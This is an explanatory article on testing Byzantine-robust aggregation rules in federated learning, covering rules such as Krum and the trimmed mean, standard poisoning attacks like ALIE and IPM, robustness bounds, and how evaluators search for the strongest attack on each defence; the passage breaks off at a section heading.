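# Testing defences against Byzantine attacks with the strongest attack on each defence

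## Shared training, aggregation rules and the standard attacks

Byzantine-robust machine learning is the study of how to train one model on many machines when some may send false results. Usually, a central server holds the model and clients hold the data. The clients compute updates to the model and send them to the server, which combines them. This setup is called distributed learning when the purpose is to share the computing, and federated learning when the data belong to different owners who would rather not hand them over. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of hospitals that want a joint model without showing each other their sensitive data.

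A Byzantine client is one that may send anything. The term comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals who must agree on a plan while traitors among them send conflicting messages. Besides malice, *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) also lists software bugs, network delays and biases in local data as possible causes. By convention, n is the total number of clients and f is the number of Byzantine ones, so n − f are honest.

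Since 2017 researchers have proposed many ways for the server to combine updates so that a minority of Byzantine clients cannot ruin the model, and others have published attacks that ruin it anyway. A defence that withstands five known attacks may still fail under a sixth, so how much a test shows about a defence depends on which attacks it includes.

### One round of training

A model is a list of d numbers, its parameters, written here as a vector w. Training tries to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is on the data. The gradient of the loss is a vector of d slopes, one for each parameter, and a small step against the gradient lowers the loss. Training in the simplest setting repeats one round hundreds or thousands of times:

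1. The server sends the current w to every client.
2. Client i draws a small random batch from its own data, computes the gradient xᵢ on that batch and sends it back.
3. The server computes R = F(x₁, …, xₙ) and replaces w by w − γR, where γ is a small number, the learning rate.

The function F is the aggregation rule. When nobody expects an attack, F is the plain average. Most researchers assume the server itself is reliable.

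Researchers call this one-gradient version FedSGD, or distributed SGD. SGD stands for stochastic gradient descent, which steps against a noisy gradient. In FedAvg, the other common version, a client takes several steps on its own data, then sends the resulting parameters wᵢ. After K local steps, the client has moved by −γ times the sum of K gradients, each computed at a different point along its path. FedAvg needs fewer messages for the same amount of computing.

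With a single local step, which of the two a client sends makes no difference, at least for the rules that Fang and colleagues study. The median of the vectors w − γxᵢ is w minus γ times the median of the xᵢ, and the distances between the vectors all shrink by the same factor, which does not affect a rule that compares them. With many local steps, the two are no longer equivalent. Each client's update then reflects more of the peculiarities of its own data, so honest updates can lie further apart and a false one is harder to distinguish from them. Such differences between honest clients' data, and so between their updates, are called heterogeneity.

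In some experiments, clients send a third kind of message, momentum, which is a running average of the client's gradients. Each new average gives the newest gradient a weight of 1 − β and the previous average a weight of β. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) uses momentum, with β set to 0.9 on its simplest tasks. "Update" below means whatever the client sends.

### Why one client can move the average anywhere

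Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, the preprint of the work mentioned above, proved that no fixed linear combination of the updates withstands even one Byzantine client. The proof takes one line. Suppose the server averages, and client n wants the result to be some vector U. It sends

xₙ = nU − (x₁ + … + xₙ₋₁).

The attacker can choose an update that cancels the honest ones and makes the average exactly U, its target. If nine of ten clients send the number 1, the tenth can make the average −5 by sending −59. Unequal weights do not prevent this, because the attacker can compensate by dividing by its own weight. Only a weight of zero would stop it, and to assign that, the server would have to know which client is lying.

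An attacker must know the other updates to make the average exactly equal to U. Without that knowledge, it can still move the average as far as it likes by sending a vector with very large entries.

### Rules that replace the average

The coordinate-wise median treats each of the d parameters separately. Its k-th entry is the median of the k-th entries of x₁, …, xₙ, or the mean of the middle two when n is even. *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) gives a small example with one parameter. Three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two Byzantine clients send −4 and −2. The average of all five is −1.14. The median is −0.1, which is much closer to the honest mean of 0.1 but has the wrong sign, so the model takes a small step in the wrong direction.

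The trimmed mean also works coordinate by coordinate. It sorts the n values, removes the f largest and the f smallest, and averages the rest:

TM = (x₍f+1₎ + … + x₍n−f₎) / (n − 2f),

where x₍j₎ is the j-th smallest value in that coordinate. Trimming limits the damage without removing it. One of the code examples in González, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025), in *ByzFL*, a software library for such experiments, has three honest clients that send (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9), with mean (4, 5, 6), and one Byzantine client that sends (−4, −5, −6). The trimmed mean with f = 1 is (2.5, 3.5, 4.5). In every coordinate the rule has thrown out the false value, but it has thrown out the largest honest value too, and the result sits below the honest mean.

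*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) lists three variants of trimmed mean in the literature: cut f values from each end, keep the n − f values nearest the median, or keep the n − 2f values nearest the median.

The geometric median looks at whole vectors. It is the point y that minimises the sum of distances

‖y − x₁‖ + … + ‖y − xₙ‖.

The geometric median minimises the sum of unsquared distances, so a distant vector pulls on it no harder than a near one. Squaring the distances would give the ordinary average, which one distant vector can pull away. No general formula gives the geometric median, so implementations approximate it.

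Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, outputs one of the updates it receives. For each i it finds the n − f − 2 other updates nearest to xᵢ and adds up their squared distances,

s(i) = Σ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖², over the n − f − 2 nearest j,

and it returns the update with the smallest score. Take n = 5, f = 1 and the values 0.8, 1.0, 1.3, 2.0 and 10. Each value has two neighbours that count. The score of 1.0 is 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.13, the lowest of the five, while the score of 10 is about 140.

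Krum scores each update against only its near neighbours because two Byzantine clients could exploit a score that ran over all the other updates. One would send a vector so remote that it shifts the centre of the whole group, and the other would send a vector at that new centre, which the rule would select. Krum's theoretical guarantee requires 2f + 2 < n.

Papers differ on the neighbour count. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) uses n − f − 1 neighbours, which raises the tolerance from f < (n − 2)/2 to f < n/2. Allouah and colleagues use n − f neighbours and count the update itself as one of them, which is equivalent. With 17 clients, 8 of them Byzantine, only the modified rule has a guarantee.

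MultiKrum averages the m updates with the lowest scores, and Krum is the case m = 1. According to *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026), practitioners clearly prefer MultiKrum, although nobody had proved it robust before that paper. Bulyan, from 2018, runs Krum repeatedly to select n − 2f updates and then applies a trimmed mean to them. Its inventors had noticed that an attacker can put a large error into a single parameter while hardly changing the distance between whole vectors. However, Bulyan tolerates fewer Byzantine clients, at most (n − 3)/4.

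Heterogeneity causes problems for every rule in this list, because an honest client with unusual data looks much like a Byzantine one. Two preparatory steps are meant to bring honest updates closer together before aggregation. Bucketing splits the updates at random into small groups and passes only each group's average to the aggregation rule. Nearest neighbour mixing (NNM) replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates nearest to it, including itself. Here, "defence" means an aggregation rule together with any such mixing, filtering, clipping or detection.

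### The standard attacks

The attacks in this section aim to lower the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. Backdoor attacks instead aim to make the model give a chosen answer on chosen inputs while it works normally on the rest, so testing them requires measuring the share of chosen inputs on which the model gives that answer.

In the table, x̄ is the mean of the honest updates and σₖ is their standard deviation in coordinate k.

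| Attack | What each Byzantine client sends | What the attacker needs to know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian noise | a random vector from N(0, s²I), with s set by the experimenter | nothing |
| Sign flipping | −x̄ | the honest mean, or an estimate of it |
| Label flipping | an update computed by the normal procedure on wrong labels | its own data only |
| A Little Is Enough (ALIE) | x̄ₖ + zσₖ in every coordinate k | the honest mean and spread, or estimates of them |
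| Inner product manipulation (IPM), also called Fall of Empires (FOE) | −εx̄, with ε > 0 | the honest mean, or an estimate of it |
| Mimic | xⱼ, the update of one honest client j | the honest updates |

Gaussian noise resembles the output of a broken machine more than that of an opponent. When s is large, the noise vectors lie far from the honest updates and from each other, and outlier-resistant rules handle this case best. Some implementations add the noise to an honest update instead of centring it on zero.

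In a label-flipping attack, a Byzantine client changes the labels of its training data, then computes its gradient as an honest client would. On data sets with ten classes, numbered 0 to 9, the attack usually replaces each label l with 9 − l, so a picture of a 2 is labelled 7.

ALIE stays within the natural spread of the honest updates and pushes every coordinate the same way, round after round. Baruch and colleagues choose z so that a few honest updates are probably even further out than the attackers', which puts the false value in the middle of the sorted list. The attacker needs s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f honest clients on its side for a majority, and z is the largest number for which Φ(z) < (n − s)/n, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In their example, 24 of 50 clients are Byzantine, so s = 2, (n − s)/n = 48/50 = 0.96, and z = 1.75.

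The formula is a rule of thumb. It divides by all 50 clients although only 26 are honest. Among 26 normally distributed values, about one is expected to lie more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, but the argument requires two. Dividing by the number of honest clients would give a z of about 1.4. However, the attack does not depend on the exact value. Baruch and colleagues report that a shift of one standard deviation was at times enough, and that they degraded the accuracy of an image classifier by 50% with 20% of the clients corrupt. The attacker does not have to see the honest updates if the clients' data are alike, because it can estimate the mean and the spread from the clients it controls. Krum is vulnerable to the same vector, since a small shift in each coordinate keeps the distances to other updates short.

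IPM exploits a gap in the early guarantees, which bounded the distance between the rule's output and the true gradient. A step lowers the loss only if the output points roughly the same way as the true gradient, meaning their inner product is positive. Near the end of training the gradient is small, so an output can be close to it and still point backwards.

Xie and colleagues tested this with 25 clients on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Of the two rules they attacked, one needed a large ε and the other a small one. Against the coordinate-wise median, they used 12 Byzantine clients and a large ε. If all 12 false values lie below the 13 honest ones, the median of the 25 is the smallest honest value. They proved that this value is negative on average when the true gradient is positive but smaller than σ/√12, or about 0.29 standard deviations.

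The attack on Krum used 11 Byzantine clients and a small ε. With that many Byzantine clients, Krum scores each vector by adding up the distances to its 12 nearest neighbours. Each false vector has 10 exact copies at distance zero, so only its distances to two honest neighbours add to its score, and the small ε keeps those distances short. Honest updates all differ, so all 12 distances add to an honest client's score. Krum therefore selects the false vector, which moves the model in a direction that increases the loss.

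Sign flipping, as Allouah and colleagues define it, is IPM with ε = 1. They write IPM as (1 − η)x̄, so their η is ε + 1, and an "attack factor" from one paper may need converting before it can be compared with one from another. Both they and González and colleagues offer versions of ALIE and IPM that search for the most damaging factor against the rule in use. These are simple tailored attacks, meaning attacks designed with knowledge of the defence they face.

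In the Mimic attack, all f Byzantine clients copy the update of the same honest client, so that client's data count f + 1 times. This does little harm when clients hold similar data. But if the copied client holds almost only examples of the digit 7, the model learns too much about that digit. Tests of whether each update looks plausible by itself cannot detect the attack, because the copied update is genuine.

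### What a threat model states

A threat model is the statement of what the attacker can do and know. A complete one covers these points:

- The attacker's aim, such as lower overall accuracy or a backdoor.
- The number f of clients it controls, and whether the server knows an upper limit on f. Krum and the trimmed mean both take such a limit as an input.
- What it controls on those clients: the whole update, or only the training data.
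- Whether the Byzantine clients cooperate, and whether they are the same clients in every round.
- What it knows about the defence.
- What it knows about the honest clients' data and updates.

Nearly everyone assumes f < n/2, because the server cannot tell which group is honest if the attacker controls half the clients or more. Other assumptions vary. Blanchard and colleagues let the Byzantine clients cooperate and give them full knowledge of the system, including the aggregation rule and every honest update. Xie and colleagues assume the same and also let the set of Byzantine clients change from round to round. The attack by Baruch and colleagues needs only the data on the corrupted clients, and they point out that an attacker who intercepts messages between clients and server could also carry it out.

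Fang and colleagues distinguish between an attacker's knowledge of the aggregation rule and its knowledge of the honest clients' data and models. They consider full knowledge of the data unrealistic in federated learning, where the data are spread over many owners, and assume such knowledge to estimate an upper bound on the threat.

### The usual experiment

An experimenter takes a public data set, splits its training examples among simulated clients on one computer, makes f of them Byzantine, and trains a model under a chosen attack and defence. The experimenter then measures test accuracy, the share of held-out examples the model classifies correctly.

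The experiments of Allouah and colleagues are typical. One of their data sets is MNIST, which contains images of handwritten digits. They train a small neural network on it for 800 rounds with batches of 25 images. There are always 17 clients, of which 4, 6 or 8 are Byzantine, leaving 13, 11 or 9 honest ones. By contrast, an example in the ByzFL library keeps the number of honest clients at ten and adds Byzantine ones. The five attacks are ALIE, IPM, sign flipping, label flipping and Mimic, with ALIE and IPM in versions that search for the best factor. They run the full training five times for each combination, each time with a different random seed, and report the highest accuracy the model reached at any point in the 800 rounds.

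How the data is split among clients matters as much as the attack. Allouah and colleagues draw each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random proportions, with parameter α. The clients hold similar mixtures of digits at α = 10, while many hold mostly one digit at α = 0.1.

With α = 0.1 and f = 4, training without any Byzantine clients reached 98% accuracy. Krum reached 10% under ALIE, no better than guessing among ten digits, and 87% under Mimic. The coordinate-wise median reached 69% under ALIE and 19% under IPM. Label flipping had limited success against robust rules in the tests of Fang and colleagues, but here it cut the median to 33% and the trimmed mean to 37%, both lower than under ALIE. The extreme split probably explains much of label flipping's strength here, since Allouah and colleagues found it much weaker than ALIE on CIFAR-10 with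 milder splits and two Byzantine clients.

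## What a robustness claim says and what a test can show

A claim that an aggregation rule is robust covers every attack that the threat model allows. The definition that Blanchard and colleagues gave in 2017 requires that, for any f Byzantine vectors, including vectors that depend on the honest ones, the rule's output still points on average in roughly the direction of the true gradient. A second condition keeps the output from varying too widely. No experiment can test every possible set of Byzantine vectors. The network that Baruch and colleagues trained on MNIST has almost 80,000 parameters, so 12 Byzantine clients choose nearly a million numbers in every round.

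The argument from the claim to the test has four steps:

1. The claim is that the damage stays below some limit under every permitted attack.
2. An experiment runs one attack, or a handful. If the damage stays below the limit, the claim holds for those attacks, and nothing follows by logic about the others.
3. If the damage exceeds the limit under a single permitted attack, the claim is false, however many other attacks the rule has survived.
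4. A pass is therefore evidence for the claim only to the extent that a defence with a weakness would probably have failed.

To put the fourth step in numbers, suppose a sound defence passes every test and a certain attack breaks one in ten unsound defences. Surviving this attack multiplies the odds that a defence is sound by 1/(1 − 0.1), or about 1.1. If the attack breaks nine in ten, the factor is 10. Repeating the weak attack on more data sets adds little evidence if the same unsound defences survive it each time.

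In the third step, the attack has to stay inside the threat model, so an attack that relies on reading the honest updates cannot refute a claim about attackers who don't see them. A refutation also applies only to the conditions of the test. If Krum fails with 11 Byzantine clients among 25, it may still do well with two. An experiment cannot refute a valid theorem, but it can show that the theorem's assumptions do not hold in the training being tested, or that its guarantee does not cover what people care about, usually accuracy.

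### Seven clients and three attacks

Five honest clients each send one number: 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12. Two Byzantine clients join them, so n = 7 and f = 2. The mean of the honest clients' numbers is 10, and a rule does well if its output is close to 10.

| The Byzantine clients send | Average | Median | Trimmed mean | Krum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1000 and −1000 | −278.6 | 9 | 9 | 9, 10 or 11 |
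| 8 and 8 | 9.43 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| 7.1 and 6.05 | 9.02 | 9 | 9 | 7.1 |

Krum here is the original version, which scores each value by its squared distances to the n − f − 2 = 3 nearest others. These are the scores:

| Value | Score when both send −1000 | Score when both send 8 | Score when they send 7.1 and 6.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 (honest) | 14 | 1 | 5.6125 |
| 9 | 6 | 3 | 5.6100 |
| 10 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
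| 11 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 12 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Byzantine values | 2,034,145 each | 1 each | 5.5225 for 7.1, 13.6075 for 6.05 |

Under the first attack, the values 9, 10 and 11 tie for the lowest Krum score. Blanchard and colleagues break ties in favour of the client with the smallest identifier, so the value Krum selects depends on how the clients are numbered, but all three are within 1 of the honest mean. A tester who ran only this attack would conclude that averaging is useless and that Krum is at least as good as the median.

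The second attack gives the opposite impression. Three clients now send 8, and each of these values is at distance zero from the other two, so Krum picks 8. The average is closer to 10 than any other output is.

The third attack, which came from a search for a more damaging one, uses the false values 7.1 and 6.05, and 7.1 wins by a small margin. Two copies of 7.1 would not work, because the honest 8 would then have two close neighbours and win with a score of 2.62 against 4.42. The second false value has to be close enough to 7.1 to support it but far enough from 8 not to support 8 as well. Pairs closer to 7 and 6 bring the output closer to 7. At exactly 7 and 6, the five values from 7 to 11 all score 6, and Krum outputs 7 if the attacker's client that sent it has the smallest identifier among the five. No pair takes Krum below 7 on these honest values.

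Under the first attack, Krum is closest to 10 (at most 1 away), followed by the median and trimmed mean (1) and then the average (288.6). Under the third attack, the average is closest (0.98 away), followed by the median and trimmed mean (1) and then Krum (2.9).

Finding the strongest attack on the median or the trimmed mean requires no search. Lowering an input never raises either output, so two Byzantine clients pull the output down as far as possible by sending very low numbers, and −1000 is low enough. The crude attack is therefore the strongest one on these two rules, but it has almost no effect on Krum.

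### The attacks of 2019

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, proved error rates for the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean and concluded that their experiments validated both rules in the adversarial setting. According to Xie and colleagues, the Byzantine clients in those experiments flipped labels. Blanchard and colleagues had tested Krum against an attacker who sends the opposite of the true gradient, greatly scaled up. The ALIE and IPM attacks then appeared as preprints in February and March 2019.

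According to Baruch and colleagues, all earlier work assumed that an attacker must change at least some parameters by a lot. To find out how large a change does harm, they first ran a trial without any defence, shifting every parameter of every client's update by the same number of standard deviations in every round. On MNIST, the best accuracy fell from 96.1% to 89.0% with a shift of 0.5 standard deviations, and to 77.8% with a shift of 1.5. On CIFAR-10, the same shifts reduced it from 59.6% to 28.4% and 17.5%. They attribute the larger drop on CIFAR-10 to the harder task, where clients' updates vary more and so give the attacker a wider range to work in.

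The attack experiment used 51 clients on MNIST, 12 of them Byzantine, the most Bulyan allows. The false updates lay 1.5 standard deviations from the mean. Krum did worst, followed by Bulyan and the trimmed mean, and plain averaging did best. Averaging diluted the shift to about 0.24 × 1.5 = 0.36 standard deviations, whereas Krum selected the false update and applied it in full. Bulyan keeps 27 of the 51 updates before it trims. If all 12 false ones are among them, their share rises from 24% to 44%.

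On CIFAR-10, with 20% of the clients corrupt and a shift of one standard deviation, Baruch and colleagues report drops in accuracy of 28% for averaging, 45% for the trimmed mean, 52% for Bulyan and 66% for Krum. These must be relative drops, since the model reached only 59.6% accuracy without an attack. They would leave accuracies of roughly 43%, 33%, 29% and 20%. With 5% of the clients corrupt, Krum lost a third of its accuracy.

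Judged by this test alone, the best choice would be no defence, but a single client can ruin an undefended average by sending enormous values. Baruch and colleagues suggest a hybrid attack in which one corrupt client does this while the others run ALIE. They sent the same false vector against every rule and count this as an advantage, because the attacker need not know which defence the server uses. It also means they did not look for the worst attack on any particular rule, so their numbers may understate what a determined attacker could do.

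Xie and colleagues fitted IPM to each rule, using a large ε against the median and a small one against Krum. They started the attacks only after training had made some progress, and averaged the results of ten runs. They tried ε = 10, 0.1, 0 and −10 against the median. The median failed at both positive values. At ε = 0, where the Byzantine clients send only zeros, training stalled. The median withstood ε = −10, which pushes training strongly in the right direction. Krum failed at ε = 1 but withstood ε = 10.

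That last result explains why Krum had passed its earlier test. The attack in that test was a very long opposite vector, which is IPM with a large ε. It had the right direction, but Krum discarded it as an outlier because of its length. For the median, Xie and colleagues think flipped labels very likely produce false values on both sides of the honest ones, so their effects largely cancel. An effective attack puts all the false values on one side.

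An attack suite, a fixed list of attacks run against every defence, can repeat this mistake if it also fixes the strength of each attack. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) writes ALIE and IPM in one formula, as the honest mean plus ζ times an attack direction. The direction is minus the standard deviation for ALIE and minus the mean for IPM. Its experiments use ζ = 1 for ALIE and ζ = 1.1 for IPM, which corresponds to ε = 0.1. A defence that passes has withstood only one strength of each attack. Optimised versions of the attacks search for the value of ζ that does the most damage.

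### A bound over all inputs

Proofs approach the problem from the other side. Allouah and colleagues define a rule F as (f, κ)-robust if, for any n vectors and any group S of n − f of them,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/(n − f)) · Σ ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖², summed over i in S,

where x̄_S is the mean of the group. If S is the honest group, the left side is the squared displacement, the squared distance in one round between the rule's output and the honest mean. The right side is κ times the variance of the honest updates. The server does not know which group is honest, so the inequality has to hold for every group of that size. Dividing by the variance makes sense because a false update is easier to hide when honest updates are spread out.

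In the seven-client example, the honest variance is (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4)/5 = 2. The median and the trimmed mean each have a ratio of 1²/2 = 0.5 under all three attacks. Krum's ratio is 2.9²/2, or about 4.2, under the third attack, and 4.5 in the limiting case where it returns 7. The average has a ratio of about 41,600 under the first attack and has no finite κ, because the attacker can always send a larger value.

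These ratios are for one set of honest values, while κ has to cover every possible set. No rule can have a κ as low as 0.5. Allouah and colleagues prove that κ is at least f/(n − 2f), which is 2/3 for seven clients, and a small case shows why. Suppose the server receives five 0s and two 1s. If the 1s are false, the honest variance is zero, so the rule must output 0 to satisfy the inequality. If instead the 1s are honest, along with three of the 0s, the honest mean is 0.4 and the variance is 0.24. The input is the same, so the output is still 0, and the ratio is 0.16/0.24 = 2/3.

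The median does worse than this on other inputs. If the honest clients send 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1 and both Byzantine clients send 0, the median is 0 and the honest mean is 0.6, so the ratio is 0.36/0.24 = 1.5.

Allouah and colleagues connect κ to training through a convergence theorem. Let Q(w) be the average loss over the honest clients' data, Q* its lowest possible value and w₀ the starting model. Let G² be a cap on the variance of the honest clients' gradients, valid for every w. Let L be a smoothness constant, which means that the gradient changes by at most L times the distance between two models. After T rounds with learning rate 1/L, the server keeps the model ŵ at which the aggregated gradient was shortest, and

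‖∇Q(ŵ)‖² ≤ 4κG² + 4L(Q(w₀) − Q*)/T.

The second term shrinks as training goes on, but the first remains unless the honest clients all have the same gradient. Some error of this kind is unavoidable, because no algorithm can guarantee an error of a smaller order than (f/n)G². The theorem assumes that every honest client computes its gradient on all its data in every round. For random batches with momentum, Allouah and colleagues prove a similar bound that holds on average over the random choices, with 36κG² in place of 4κG².

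### The 2026 bounds for Krum and MultiKrum

A rule that is (f, κ)-robust for κ = 5 is also (f, κ)-robust for κ = 50, so the definition does not give each rule a single κ. Bareilles and colleagues therefore define κ* as the largest ratio of squared displacement to variance over all inputs and all groups S. Any proven κ is an upper bound on κ*, and an attack on one round of aggregation proves a lower bound, because the ratio for any single set of inputs cannot exceed κ*.

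For Krum, their new upper bound is (1 + √2)² · (n − f)/(n − 2f). The first factor is about 5.83, where Allouah and colleagues had 6, so the gain is small. The lower bound improved much more. It was f/(n − 2f), the minimum for any rule, and is now (n − 1)/(n − 2f + 1) for odd n and (n − 2)/(n − 2f + 2) for even n. For MultiKrum with m = n − f, the upper bound is

(n − f)/(n − 2f) · (√((n − 2f)/(n − f)) + √(2f/(n − f)) + f/(n − f))²,

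and the lower bound is 4f/(n − 2f) when n > 3f. The table applies these formulas, and those of Allouah and colleagues for the other rules, to three sizes of system.

| Bounds on κ* | n = 7, f = 2 | n = 17, f = 4 | n = 100, f = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any rule | at least 0.67 | at least 0.44 | at least 0.13 |
| Trimmed mean | at most 6.7 | at most 3.9 | at most 0.84 |
| Coordinate-wise or geometric median | at most 11.1 | at most 8.3 | at most 5.1 |
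| Krum, 2023 upper bound | at most 10 | at most 8.7 | at most 6.8 |
| Krum, 2026 | 1.5 to 9.7 | 1.6 to 8.4 | 1.2 to 6.6 |
| MultiKrum with m = n − f, 2026 | 2.7 to 7.1 | 1.8 to 5.3 | 0.5 to 2.6 |

With 100 clients, 10 of them Byzantine, κ* is at most 0.84 for the trimmed mean and at least 1.2 for Krum, so the trimmed mean is more robust by this measure. Krum's κ* stays near 1 or above even when f is tiny, which is plausible because Krum returns a single client's update.

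The comparison between Krum and MultiKrum, which interests practitioners most, remains open. MultiKrum has the better upper bound, but the two ranges overlap in all three columns. MultiKrum's upper bound is also loose. When f = 0 and m = n, the rule averages all the honest updates and has no error, but the formula gives 1.

In 2022, *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* proved a guarantee for an adapted MultiKrum, so the claim by Bareilles and colleagues to the first proof that MultiKrum is robust needs qualification. The 2022 guarantee limits the displacement to a multiple λ of the largest distance between two honest updates. The square of that distance is at most 2(n − f) times the variance, so the guarantee also implies a finite κ. But a κ derived this way grows with the number of clients, and the 2026 bound by Bareilles and colleagues does not.

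The bounds of 2023 and 2026 both concern an adapted Krum that counts one more neighbour than the original. Bareilles and colleagues treat the two as the same rule, but they give different results in the seven-client example. With four neighbours instead of three, Krum returns 10, 9 and 9 under the three attacks, so the ratio of 4.2 for the original cannot be compared with the table. The adapted rule needs its own attack. If both Byzantine clients send 7.5, the honest 8 has the lowest score, 5.5 against 6.5 for the 9, and the rule returns 8. The ratio is then 2²/2 = 2, above the general lower bound of 1.5 for a system of this size.

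### Whether proofs make attack experiments unnecessary

A proof covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet, which no attack suite can do. A rule with a proven κ still needs testing, though, because the theorem bounds displacement or the length of a gradient, and the user of a model wants accuracy.

A rule with a small κ can still allow a shift large enough to do serious damage. A shift of z standard deviations in every coordinate has a squared length of z² times the variance. In the trial by Baruch and colleagues, a shift of half a standard deviation cut CIFAR-10 accuracy from 59.6% to 28.4%, though its squared length was only 0.25 times the variance. With 12 Byzantine clients among 51, no rule can have a κ below 12/27, or 0.44, so even the best possible guarantee allows a shift of that size in every round. An experiment can test whether an attacker can produce that shift in the same direction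 every time, which the bound does not settle. The direction matters because SGD tolerates some noise, so shifts in random directions may do little harm.

A limit on displacement also does not restrict its direction, and IPM exploits this. If we subtract 9 from every number in the seven-client example, the honest clients send −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, with mean 1, and the values in the third attack become −1.9 and −2.95. The distances do not change, so the original Krum returns −1.9 and the ratio is still 4.2, but the output now has the opposite sign to the honest mean. The median returns 0, so the model does not move.

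A small gradient at the end of training doesn't guarantee a good model either, because the gradient also vanishes at saddle points and at poor solutions. Baruch and colleagues note that Bulyan's inventors raised this objection to Krum's convergence proof in 2018.

The bounds are also loose. For the trimmed mean with 17 clients and 4 Byzantine ones, κ is 3.9 and the permanent term 4κG² is about 15G², so the final gradient may be almost four times as long as G. If the gradient at the start of training is shorter than that, the theorem does not guarantee any progress. The bounds are a poor guide to which rule will do better in practice. The coordinate-wise median and the geometric median have the same κ in the table, but in the MNIST experiments of Allouah and colleagues with these client numbers, the lowest accuracy over five attacks was 19% for the coordinate-wise median and 58% for the geometric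 median.

Finally, the theorems have assumptions, and an attacker is free to strike where they fail. Xie and colleagues did not claim that the earlier proofs were wrong. The guarantee for Krum by Blanchard and colleagues does promise an output in roughly the right direction, but only while the true gradient is longer than η times the typical error of one client's gradient, where

η² = 2 · (n − f + (f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1))/(n − 2f − 2)).

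The IPM experiment had 25 clients, 11 of them Byzantine, which makes η about 59. Larger batches reduce the error, but only in proportion to the square root of the batch size. If the error were as large as the gradient at the batch size of 50 that Xie and colleagues used, each client would need batches of about 170,000 images to meet the condition, but CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. The condition also becomes harder to meet as training succeeds and the gradient shrinks. The theorem therefore probably never applied to this experiment.

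The error rates that Yin, Chen and colleagues proved for the median and the trimmed mean hold only if the gradient distribution is not too skewed or heavy-tailed in any coordinate. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) compares this with a weaker assumption, that the variance in any single direction is at most σ². Under that assumption, with a Byzantine share of ε and d parameters, both rules can be off by an amount of order σ√(εd), while the best possible error is of order σ√ε. Although d does not appear in κ, it affects the error through the variance, which is summed over all coordinates. For the CIFAR-10 network that Baruch and colleagues attacked, which has about a million parameters, the factor √d is about 1,000.

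## How the strongest attack on a given defence is found

The strongest attack on a defence is the one that leaves the finished model with the lowest accuracy, out of all the attacks the threat model allows. An attack in this sense is a complete strategy. In each round it takes everything the attacker has seen so far and returns the f vectors that the Byzantine clients send. Let A be the set of permitted strategies, and let acc(F, a) be the final accuracy of a model trained with defence F under strategy a. The strongest attack is

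a* = the strategy a in A that minimises E[acc(F, a)],

where E is the average over the random choices in training. The answer depends on F, and also on the data, the model and the number of Byzantine clients, so no attack is the strongest in general.

Nobody can compute a* for a realistic training run. An attacker that chooses a million numbers in each round chooses a billion over a thousand rounds, and measuring how one choice affects the final accuracy requires training a model to the end. The usual way to search so large a space is to follow a gradient. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr pointed out in *Manipulating the Byzantine* (2021) that this is difficult here because most robust rules are not differentiable. With Krum, for example, a small change in a false vector has no effect unless it alters which update Krum selects.

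Evaluators therefore usually simplify the problem in three ways. They measure damage by the displacement in a single round, they fix the direction of the false vector and search only for its length, and they have all Byzantine clients send the same vector. Any attack found this way is still permitted, so its damage is a lower bound on the worst possible damage.

In the seven-client example, sending identical vectors weakens the attack on the original Krum. Two copies of 7.1 failed, and so does any other pair of identical values below 8. If both lie a distance a below 8, each scores a² + (a + 1)², while the honest 8 scores at most 2a² + 1, which is smaller. The displacement is therefore at most 2, compared with 2.9 for the pair 7.1 and 6.05. An evaluator who tried only identical values would find a ratio of squared displacement to variance of 2, less than half of the 4.2 that the better attack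 reaches.

### Tuning the strength of a known attack

The search that needs the least computation keeps a standard attack and varies its strength. The ByzFL library of González and colleagues does this in its attacks Opt-ALIE and Opt-IPM. In every round, the simulated attacker tries each attack factor in a preset grid. For each factor, it forms the false vector, runs the aggregation rule on the false and honest updates together, and measures the distance between the output and the honest mean. It then sends the vector that gave the largest distance. This requires one extra aggregation per grid value and no extra training. The attacker must know both the rule and the honest updates.

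Tuning can make an attack much stronger. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attacked several rules on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients, 10 of them Byzantine. For these numbers, the formula that Baruch and colleagues gave for ALIE yields a shift of only about 0.47 standard deviations. ALIE lowered accuracy by 22.8 percentage points under the trimmed mean and 20.7 under the median. The attack that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr designed for these two rules lowered it by 45.8 and 40.9 points. On this data set, their attack was largely ALIE with a better factor, since it used the same direction, apart from the sign, but searched for the length of the shift instead of taking it from the formula.

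A grid search does not help if the direction is wrong. In an example from González and colleagues, with ten honest clients, two Byzantine clients and very heterogeneous data, the server clips the updates and mixes them by NNM before it applies the trimmed mean. The model trains well under Opt-ALIE but does worse under the other two attacks they tried. A coarse grid can also miss the factors that do damage. If Krum accepts false vectors only up to a short distance from the honest mean, the grid may jump from a harmless factor to one that Krum rejects.

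### Optimising against a known rule

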